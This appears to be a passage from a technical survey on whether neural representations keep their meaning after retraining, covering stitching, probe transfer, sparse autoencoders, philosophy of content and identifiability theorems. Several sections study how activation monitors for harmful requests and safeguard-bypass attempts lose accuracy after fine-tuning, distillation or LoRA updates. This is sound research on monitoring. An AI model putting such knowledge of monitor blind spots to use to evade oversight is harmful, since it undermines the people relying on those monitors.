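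They attribute these results to clustering. If the sender groups its inputs into well-separated clusters, the map only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver associates with the right answer. For a yes-or-no concept, we can write down such a map. Let a₁ and a₀ be the sender's average activations with and without a person, and let t₁ and t₀ be the receiver's. Then

T(a) = t₀ + [(a − a₀)·(a₁ − a₀) / ‖a₁ − a₀‖²] (t₁ − t₀)

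sends a₀ to t₀ and a₁ to t₁. The formula works for any two distinct averages, whatever feature of the images separates them. If each cluster is tight, nearly every image ends up close to an activation that the receiver classifies correctly.

Making the map simpler does not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the map, and with a mild penalty the colour network still stitched almost perfectly into the digit network. Stronger penalties often broke this join, but they also often stopped the colour network from stitching to itself.

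Most of these experiments depart from the method of Bansal and colleagues, who compared networks trained on the same kind of images. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and say the departure was necessary to rule out leaked information. The original colour experiment is therefore the most relevant to a retrained network, since both networks could do the same task on the same images but used different evidence.

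### Inputs that one network cannot tell apart

Suppose the old warehouse network recognises people by their shape and the new one by their reflective vests. If everyone in the operator's photographs wears a vest, the map can join the two networks without any loss. The difference appears only with a worker who has no vest. If the new layers give this worker the same activations as an empty aisle, no map can separate the worker from the aisle.

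Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, use such blind spots as a test. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the join are almost the same as for x. The resulting image x′ may still produce quite different activations from x in the receiver.

They then train the map on the artificial images, so that the stitched network gives the same answer for x′ as the receiver's original network. Because x′ and x produce similar activations in the sender, the map in effect learns to connect the activations for x with the receiver's answer for x′. If the receiver also treats the two images alike, that answer is right for x, and the stitched network will work on ordinary test images. Otherwise the map learns wrong answers and the stitched network does badly on those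 images.

The receiver in their main experiment was a CIFAR-10 classifier. One sender had learned to rely on small coloured patterns that the researchers had added to the images to indicate the category. In ordinary stitching, this sender scored as highly similar to the receiver at deep layers, even with direct matching, so Balogh and Jelasity's remedy would not have revealed the difference. With the artificial images, agreement between the stitched network and the receiver quickly fell to chance. It fell less for a self-supervised sender, and still less for one that differed only in its seed.

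The method also reduced a related problem, in which the map learns to use a cue that neither network uses. In a warehouse, the cue might be a camera's timestamp, if people mostly appear during the day shift.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared their stitching results with CKA, computed on both ordinary and artificial images. Both methods found differences on the artificial images that they had missed on ordinary ones. But the two methods could still disagree considerably on the artificial images, so CKA is not a substitute for stitching here.

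The test has several weaknesses. It cannot work if the map learns from the correct labels instead of the receiver's answers, because x and x′ have the same label. On a large Transformer, one version did not even show that a network was equivalent to itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging the scores.

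A low score is also hard to interpret. The artificial images start as noise and may not resemble anything a camera would record, so two networks could respond differently to them and still respond alike to every photo of a real aisle. This may partly explain why networks that differ only in their seed score lower.

### What a successful stitch means for the "person" rule

If the new network's early layers can be stitched into the old network without loss of performance, the old network's later layers can work with the new activations once the map has translated them. This is established only for the tested task and photographs, and the new layers may still detect people from different evidence.

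If few of the photographs show people, a stitched network could miss every person and still stay within the 3% penalty that Bansal and colleagues observed between ordinary networks. The operator should therefore count missed people and false alarms separately.

Photographs that separate the possible cues, such as workers without vests and vests hanging on a shelf, are more informative. If the old network classifies these correctly and the stitched one does not, either the new layers have lost the relevant information or the map has not learned to pass it on. The operator can find out which by retraining the map with some of these photographs added to its training set, then testing the stitched network on others.

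The vehicle has no map between the new layers and its old readout, so the readout can fail even when the stitching penalty is zero, for example if two neurons have swapped places. Unless the operator installs the map in the vehicle, the relevant test omits it and applies the old readout unchanged to the new network's activations.

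## Following one concept through fine-tuning and distillation

Applying the old readout unchanged to the new network is one of three direct ways to check a single concept after retraining:

- Direction angle: find the concept direction in each network and measure the angle between the two.
- Frozen accuracy: run the old probe on the new network's activations.
- Refitting gap: train a new probe on the new network and see how much better it does than the frozen one.

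An example with a two-neuron layer shows what each check can miss. In the old network, an image with a person gives the activations (3, 0) and an image of an empty aisle gives (0, 0). The readout detects a person when the first activation is above 1.5.

| New activations (person; empty aisle) | Angle | Frozen AUC | Refitted AUC | Old readout's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2); (0, 0) | 34° | 1 | 1 | Correct |
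| (1, 0); (−2, 0) | 0° | 1 | 1 | Misses every person |
| (0, 3); (0, 0) | 90° | 0.5 | 1 | Misses every person |
| (3, 0); (0, 0), but only for people in vests | 0° | 1 | 1 | Correct while everyone wears a vest |

In the first row, the angle gives a false alarm. In the second row, the first activation has dropped by 2 for every image. This changes neither the angle nor the AUC, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the images. In the third row, the refitting gap shows that the network still represents people and that a new readout would work. The last row passes all three checks because the photographs do not separate people from vests. A sign reversal, which similarity scores cannot detect, would give an angle of 180° and a frozen AUC of 0.

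### Probes for harmful requests in four model families

Tsatsos applied all three checks to probes that detect harmful requests. The probes came from four base language models, each with two successors trained from its weights. One was a distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples produced with the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The other was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model.

The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, a safe prompt about killing a computer process has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, then trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The concept direction was the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones.

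| Base model (AUC of its own probe) | Successor | Rotation of the direction | Frozen AUC | Change | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | −0.003 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | −0.006 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | −0.011 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | +0.017 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | +0.003 | 0.923 |
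| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | +0.027 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | +0.010 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | +0.006 | 0.948 |

The directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the frozen probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. The results don't rule out a modest loss, since the confidence intervals for the distilled models extend to −0.045. Those intervals are also too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data.

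The refitted probes scored higher than the frozen ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe improved by 0.027 but still scored 0.025 lower than the refitted one. Fine-tuning had made the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart, and the frozen probe's score reflected only part of that improvement.

To check whether a rotation of 30 degrees was unusually large, Tsatsos compared it with the rotation of 38 control directions unrelated to safety. The labels for 35 of these came from every way of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. Labels for the other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 directions based on splits in three model families, and slightly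 less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general, and an operator who found that "person" had moved by 30 degrees would need similar controls to know whether that was unusual.

The angle also depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos divided each neuron's activation by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions. Without this step, a few neurons with very large activations dominate the result. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, the cosine between the unscaled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used.

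### Why a probe can miss a rotation

A probe's score, w·x + b, stays the same when an activation moves at right angles to w. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, such movements span 4,095 dimensions. In the first row of the two-neuron table, for example, the second neuron starts to respond to people, which turns the concept direction by 34 degrees, but the readout gives that neuron no weight.

A frozen probe can still lose accuracy relative to a refitted one, because a refitted probe can use the new response. Tsatsos worked out how much it should lose in a simple case. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds in the new network, and the old probe points θ degrees away from the line between their centres. Projecting the clouds onto the probe's direction multiplies the distance between the centres by cos θ and leaves the spread of each cloud unchanged. If d′ is the distance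 divided by the spread, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The frozen probe should therefore keep a fraction cos θ of the refitted probe's d′.

For the distilled models, cos θ was between 0.82 and 0.86, but the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. In the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the refitted probe's AUC of 0.881 and the angle of 34.9 degrees imply a frozen AUC of about 0.83, but the actual figure was 0.875. This may be because the clouds are not round. If the direction turned partly towards dimensions in which both kinds of prompt vary widely, a refitted probe would gain little from the extra distance. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four model families, and the instruction-tuned models did not show it consistently.

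### What the probes were reading

A frozen probe can keep its accuracy by continuing to rely on the wrong cue. Tsatsos tested for this by training classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one, which used counts of short character sequences, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, so they were detecting more than alarming words.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and benign requests that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.640 there, and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful, so Tsatsos concluded that the probes respond partly to how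 harmful a request sounds.

The thresholds also failed to carry over from XSTest to OR-Bench. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, which generally scored lower.

The probes may have detected much the same mixture of harm and alarming language in both versions of a model, so the stable AUC does not show that they detect harmfulness in either. Likewise, a warehouse readout that had always relied on vests could stay accurate through every retraining.

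### Updates that break frozen probes

Other updates have done much more damage to frozen probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, made 2,520 comparisons across two chat models, four kinds of probe, six layers and twelve updates. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights.

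Quantisation lowered a frozen probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of comparisons. LoRA did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantised model in 54%. In about 14% of the comparisons involving LoRA, the AUC fell below 0.70, the level below which Duan considers a probe unusable.

The damage depended heavily on the concept. The table combines all the updates, including the mostly harmless quantisation.

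| What the probe detects | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in AUC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −0.067 |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −0.100 |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −0.117 |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts | 8% | −0.005 | −0.033 |

The most stable probe was trained on XSTest, the dataset Tsatsos used, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of concept. The methods also differed, since Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and picked a layer that worked well in the base model, while Duan used the final token and the same six layers throughout. Duan suggests that personal information may be fragile because it depends on fine details of the text, which may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning displaces more easily. "Person"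 could have the same weakness if it has little variance.

The last column also shows why a small change in AUC can be misleading. The typical high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 of AUC, but its detection rate fell by 12 percentage points at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. A vehicle has to act on a threshold, so the operator should compare how many people are missed at a fixed false-alarm rate, as well as AUC.

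Refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy in the 42 cases Duan checked. The fine-tuned models still distinguished the two classes, but in a way that the old probes could no longer decode accurately.

Duan also repaired the frozen probes without new labels. The method runs both networks on the same unlabelled inputs, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This resembles stitching with direct matching, except that the mapped activations go only to the probe. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. In the warehouse, fitting the map would probably require plenty of photographs of people, because a map fitted mostly to empty aisles could reproduce their activations closely and still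 be inaccurate for photographs of people.

### What a refitting gap can and cannot separate

The refitting gap may be the part of the accuracy loss caused by rotation, and the refitted probe's own decline may reflect lost information. Both were substantial in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, in which Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a language model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probe had to identify which of several items in the prompt belonged to a named entity. The accuracy of a probe fitted at the start of training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792.

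Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that these figures do not separate rotation from information loss. The refitted probe is linear and trained on a limited number of examples, so its performance can decline even if the information remains in another form. Stretching or skewing, as well as rotation, can cause the gap between the two probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a study of how to make activations easier to explain, reports an example in which probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The best rotation recovered only about half of the drift, and full recovery required other linear changes in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

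A frozen probe can fail even when the network's weights haven't changed. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines methods that adapt a language model by changing what comes before the input. A probe trained with the original prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on that prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 after adaptation. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that adaptation changed the concept. If the warehouse operator installs a new network and a new image crop together, running the old network on the new crops would show how much of a failure comes from the crop.

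### Directions that diverge while probes still transfer

Image networks can show a much larger change of direction than the one Tsatsos measured. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv3, a general image model, before and after fine-tuning to recognise individual gorillas. The fine-tuning trained the model to place pictures of the same gorilla close together, without using labels for sex or age. The researchers then trained linear probes for sex and age and tested them on gorillas that were not used to train either the model or the probes. On the fine-tuned model, the probes reached an AUC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. Sex was about as easy to decode from the original model.

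For sex, the cosine between the two models' probe directions fell from about 0.95 (an angle of about 18 degrees) in the first layer to 0.25 (about 76 degrees) in the last. But each model's probes worked well on the other model's activations through most of the network, and became much less accurate only near the output. The probes for age followed the same overall pattern, although in the middle layers they transferred better from one model to the other than in reverse.

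The cosines probably overstate how far the concept itself moved, because separately trained probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. In the distilled language models that Tsatsos tested, for example, the cosine between old and refitted probe weights was 0.67 to 0.77, while the cosine between the safety directions was 0.82 to 0.86. Fitting several probes to the same network would show how much of the angle between probes comes from the fitting.

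Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model used the direction. They moved the activations for a picture towards the opposite sex and checked which other gorillas were then its closest matches. At a moderate strength, 24% of the pictures switched from same-sex to opposite-sex matches, compared with less than 4% when they moved the activations in random directions. This is evidence that the fine-tuned model used the direction, but it does not show that the original model used it in the same way.

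The probe may have relied partly on cues other than the animal's sex. For pictures of females nursing an infant, maps of the pixels that influenced the probe often highlighted the infant. A separate test on polar bears had a similar problem: two of the zoos in the dataset had only females, so the background could indicate the sex. If both versions of a network represent infants or zoo enclosures, a probe that relies on these cues will transfer well between them.

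### When two networks share a probe space

Lee and Kondor set out conditions under which probes from two networks have an exact common basis. Take k independent linear probes on one network, together with all their weighted combinations. Each probe assigns a score to every input, and the set of all these score patterns is the network's concept family. The theorem has two main conditions:

1. The probes on the two networks produce exactly the same concept family on the inputs under comparison.
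2. In each network, no probe with nonzero weights gives every input a score of zero. Different probes then always produce different score patterns.

Suppose we ignore the directions in each activation space that don't affect the output of any of its probes. By the theorem, the remaining spaces are two copies of the same k-dimensional space, even if one layer has 4,096 neurons and the other 5,120.

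If we choose k independent score patterns from the shared family, the second condition gives each network exactly one probe for each pattern. An activation's k scores on these probes therefore serve as its coordinates, and activations that differ only in invisible directions get the same coordinates. Because the two networks' probes produce the same patterns, each input has the same coordinates in both networks.

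For a single concept, with one probe per network and no offsets, the first condition is very demanding because it requires the two probes' scores to be proportional on every input. An operator who knew this would already know most of what they could learn from the theorem about "person". The constant of proportionality could also be negative, in which case the two probes' scores would have opposite signs. The theorem does not imply that a frozen probe will work, since each network may need different weights to produce the same scores.

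The theorem applies to any layer that meets its conditions. Lee and Kondor argue that networks with identical outputs meet these conditions at the final layer, but they note that the same may not hold for middle layers. They also prove an approximate version for real probes. Its error is at most proportional to the disagreement between the two concept families, divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of the table of probe weights. Near-duplicate probes make that singular value small, so ten varied probes can be more useful than fifty similar ones.

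In one test, 11 safety probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B were moved to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. Both models were run on the same unlabelled text to fit a map between the spaces the probes read. Without any labelled examples for Mistral, the AUC for five main concepts ranged from 0.67 for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards to 0.97 for sentiment. On Qwen, the AUC was 0.97 for bypass attempts and 0.98 for sentiment. A control model with random weights stayed near chance on four of the five concepts.

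A map through a limited set of probes cannot transfer every concept. In another test, only 1.4% of the direction for privacy violations lay in the space covered by the other probes. Transfer through that space gave an AUC of 0.68 on Mistral, while a map of the full activations gave 0.93. Lee and Kondor consider the lower figure a useful warning that the probes do not cover the concept. For the warehouse, the full map would probably give a better "person" readout, but the operator would need labelled images to confirm that it worked.

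### Features that persist but respond to different inputs

A probe can follow only a concept that someone has chosen, but sparse autoencoders can follow thousands of concepts at once by breaking activations down into features. Researchers usually train the autoencoder on the old network and then freeze it. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out, any change in the feature activations must then come from the model.

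Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained such dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and used 100 of them to describe the activation for one token. The share of the variance in activations that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the base models processed chat conversations instead of web text, and by another 2% to 3% when the dictionaries were applied to the chat models. The base models' features were therefore still adequate for describing the chat models.

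Galichin and colleagues tested whether the old dictionaries still worked only because fine-tuning had hardly changed the activations. They looked at tokens for which the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the old dictionaries reconstructed the chat activations with 0.3 to 0.7 times the error from using the base activations to estimate them.

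However, the active features often differed. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, this means they shared about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this change feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes which inputs activate them. The researchers selected tokens with large changes, so the overlap would probably be higher over all tokens. Some of the turnover may also be trivial, because a small change can push a feature out of the top 100.

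Their case study of refusals gives stronger evidence. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful requests, and only five features appeared on both lists. Interventions on the chat model showed that the features on its own list could largely account for whether it refused a request, while those on the base model's list had much less effect. All the features came from the base model's dictionary, so the chat model had begun to use existing features on requests that had not activated them before.

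An old dictionary cannot directly name a feature that exists only in the new network. Crosscoders, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, address this by learning one dictionary for both networks. Each feature j has a strength fⱼ for every input and a separate direction in each network, so that, apart from constant offsets,

old activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(old)

new activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(new)

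If a feature's direction has near-zero length in one network, the feature appears to belong only to the other. If both directions are about equally long, the networks appear to share it. Another post in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the two directions of a shared feature most often have a cosine near 1, but that many pairs are much less well aligned. A frozen readout may therefore stop working even when the feature is shared.

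The training method can also make a shared feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens. The standard method penalises each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its directions in the two models. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero even though the feature is still present. Alternatively, the crosscoder may represent the same concept in the base model through other features.

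To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues compared how strongly each supposedly new feature contributed to the base model's activations and to the chat model's. A base-to-chat ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In Gemma 2 2B, many of the 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model were also present in the base model. Another training method, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and does not penalise length, largely avoided the problem. With this method, they still found features specific to the chat model, including some for false information and personal questions.

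Feature drift is another problem for crosscoders, because fⱼ has the same value in both networks for any given input. If a feature responds to people in the old network and to wet floors in the new one, a single dictionary entry cannot describe it. The crosscoder would need separate entries, which could look like one feature disappearing and another appearing.

Summary statistics can hide the same change in a fixed dictionary. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracks each feature's average activation and its firing rate, the share of examples on which it is active. Suppose a "person" feature is active on 100 of 10,000 warehouse photographs before retraining, and on 100 photographs of wet floors afterwards. If it is equally strong both times, its average activation and firing rate will not change. The operator has to compare the feature's activity photograph by photograph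 to see that it now responds to something else.

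## Whether the same geometry amounts to the same meaning

If a feature responds to people before retraining and to wet floors afterwards, its meaning has changed. Similarity measures compare how two networks arrange their inputs, so they are evidence about meaning only if that arrangement is related to what a network's states stand for. In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers debated whether it is, and one reply was an early version of today's measures.

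### Content as a position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's content, or what it represents, is its position in a space of similarities. In one of his examples, a space for faces, each dimension is a feature that affects how alike two faces look, such as the width of the nose, and each face occupies its own small region. In a neural network, the corresponding space is the space of activations, and on his account concepts close together in it have similar contents.

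Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings that the view explains. People largely agree about which things are similar, and they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, grouped the hard "c" with "k" and kept vowels apart from consonants, much as human listeners do. The view also allows people to share a concept to some degree. A theory that required identical contents might imply that nobody ever shares a concept, because no two people share all their beliefs.

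Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland's proposal can compare two concepts only if they lie in the same space. To compare your concept with mine, we would first have to establish that our spaces have the same dimensions, which is the problem of sameness of meaning again. Their 1999 paper, *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, uses Nebraska as an example. If you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, your space has a dimension that mine lacks. Churchland's theory has no rule for how much this makes our concepts of Nebraska differ.

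They also argue that similarity is too weak a relation for a theory of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. Terms with merely similar meanings may apply to different things. In the warehouse example, "person in a reflective vest" is very similar to "person", but a vehicle that follows a rule about people in reflective vests may drive into an aisle that a rule about people would have closed.

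### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell replied that the dimensions need not match. They argued that if closeness captures content, two networks represent their inputs in the same way when the distances between the inputs' activations are the same in both. Their method, an early form of RSA, correlates the Euclidean distances between activations in one network with those in the other, so it can compare networks with different numbers of neurons.

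Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings at 12 wavelengths. They gave each network the samples in one of four formats, which they compare to the sensory systems of different species. Three formats encoded the readings as decimals, binary digits or overlapping bumps of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

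Networks trained on the same input format from different starting weights had distance correlations above 0.87. The hidden layers of networks trained on any of the first three formats had correlations above 0.8 with one another, even though the binary and decimal inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 before training. Networks that received list numbers had somewhat lower correlations with the rest.

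Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as redness. Matching patterns of neural activity matches contents only if similar patterns have similar contents, and Churchland had given no argument for that. It does not follow from physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, either. Even if identical brain states always have identical contents, states that merely occupy corresponding positions in two different brains may have different contents.

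Their example is the concept of a rock. Suppose my space has only three dimensions, which run from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Yours has the same three plus a dimension for how alive things are, and you believe that rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts of a rock agree on every dimension we share, but they hardly seem alike. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion of comparing two spaces by finding the smaller inside the larger. It is less damaging to Laakso and Cottrell's method, which computes distances over all the dimensions. Your rocks would be unusually close to your animals, so the correlation between our distances would fall if the examples included some animals.

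### Structure, reference and use

A deeper objection is that relations among representations do not determine what the representations refer to. Churchland holds that a concept gets its content from its position along the dimensions of a space, so the dimensions must get their content in some other way. Fodor and Lepore read him as accepting that they get it from causal relations with the world, so that a dimension represents redness because red things affect it. They then ask why the concept of a dog should not get its content from dogs in the same way. If it did, its position would not be needed to explain its content.

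In the layer with two neurons and four images, the activations form a rectangle whose long side represents lighting and whose short side represents whether a person is present. A second network, shown bright and dim aisles with and without a forklift, could produce the same rectangle, so the shape does not determine whether the short side represents people or forklifts.

However, Laakso and Cottrell's method uses more than shape, because it labels each point with the input that produced it and compares distances between points with the same labels. Every measure in use today does this by putting the same input in the same row of both tables. The comparison therefore already includes the causal link to the world that Fodor and Lepore ask for, but only for the inputs in the tables.

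Suppose that, as in the stitching example, the old network's second neuron responds to the human shape and the new network's to reflective vests. If everyone in the four photographs wears a vest, the two tables are identical and every measure gives a perfect score. Suppose a fifth photograph shows a person in a dark coat in a dim aisle. The old network's activations are (−2, 1), as for any other person in a dim aisle, but the new network's are (−2, −1), as for an empty dim aisle. The new network misses this person, yet linear CKA over all five photographs is still 0.97.

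"The same meaning" can therefore refer to the same structure (the arrangement of a set of inputs), the same reference (for a concept like "person", the same extension), or the same use. Similarity scores measure structure, and the example of the dark coat separates structure from reference. An example from Fodor and Lepore separates structure from use. In it, the function of a pattern of activity in a few neurons is to make an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections among themselves, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might no longer cause flight, because its effects would also depend on the other neurons. Retraining only the later layers of the warehouse network could likewise change the use of "person" without changing its structure.

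Neuroscientists face a related difficulty when they use RSA to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that findings about primate vision could contradict each other because researchers draw incorrect conclusions about mechanism from these comparisons.

Churchland's side can still reasonably reply that a rectangle is a very simple shape, while a network that represents thousands of varied inputs produces an intricate one. There may be few ways to produce such a shape without representing much the same things. Whether this is true is partly a mathematical question, and several theorems address it.

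### When equal outputs force matching representations

Identifiability theorems state how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove one for networks that compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, g(y) is a vector of weights for label y, and the sum runs over all possible labels y′. Many image classifiers and language models have this form. For a language model, the labels are the possible next tokens.

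Suppose that an old network, with f and g, and a new one, with f* and g*, give every label the same probability for an input x. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the probability of one label, a, by that of another, b. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))·f*(x).
2. Repeat this for M pairs of labels, where M is the number of neurons in the layer. Put the M difference vectors into the columns of two square tables, L and L*, so that Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).
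3. If both tables are invertible, then f*(x) = A f(x), where A = (L*ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ.

The table A depends only on the labels, so the same linear map works for every input on which the networks agree. For those inputs, every readout of the old layer has an exact counterpart in the new one, preserving both structure and reference. The frozen readout can still fail when applied unchanged to the new layer, as in Lee and Kondor's similar result.

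The tables can be invertible only if the network has at least M + 1 labels and the label vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has about 50,000 tokens as labels, far more than the number of neurons in the layer. A warehouse network with 512 neurons would need at least 513 labels. If it had only "person" and "no person", step 1 would give a single equation, that the two networks' "person" scores are equal, and would leave the other 511 dimensions unconstrained.

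Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on four sizes of GPT-2 using about 2,000 sentences. The models' outputs were not equal, so the theorem did not strictly apply, but SVCCA scores between the models were much higher for the last hidden layer than for three earlier layers. In a smaller experiment with images, representations from separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data or larger networks.

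### When outputs are only close

Retrained networks never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs do not guarantee that their last hidden layers are linearly related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this by constructing two networks whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close in KL divergence but whose last hidden layers have no linear relation.

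In the first network, every label has a weight vector of the same length, ρ, and the activations for each label's images cluster around the direction of its vector. The second network has the same vectors but assigns them to different labels, and each cluster moves with its label. The clusters have new neighbours, but each image's activations are still closest to the vector for its own label. As ρ grows, both networks assign nearly all the probability to the same label for each image, so their probabilities converge, but the activations don't change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

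Something similar happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last hidden layer. In one network, the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Their output probabilities differed substantially (KL divergence of about 1.1), so this pair shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, but the evidence that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee them comes from the construction.

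KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to labels with very low probability. Two warehouse networks might both assign 99.99% probability to "person" for the same photograph, while one ranks "mannequin" second and the other ranks "pallet" second. Those small probabilities contain much of the information about how each network arranges its concepts.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a stricter distance between outputs. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so a step from 0.001 to 0.00001 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.001, and it uses the worst case over labels instead of an average. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where 0 is a perfect match. The dissimilarity measure does not count differences due to linear maps that leave a network's outputs unchanged.

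The guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two neurons but about 0.001 for 512. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. The theorem also requires a slightly stronger diversity condition than Roeder and colleagues' theorem does, and it covers only the last hidden layer and the label vectors. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

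### Hard tasks and minimal networks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) presents a theory of earlier layers. It starts from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network can solve it, so any two solutions must be more alike. The theory concerns two solutions to the same task, unlike the Platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained on different tasks or media.

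Their first theorem gives conditions under which a linear match between layers forces a match between individual neurons. It covers networks with common nonlinear functions, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A ReLU neuron has a kink at zero, where its output starts to rise. Suppose an affine map relates the inputs to the neurons of one layer in the two networks, and another affine map does the same for the next layer. Affine maps cannot create or remove kinks, so each kink that affects the next layer must occur at the same place in both networks. The neurons that produce these kinks must then match, apart from order and scale.

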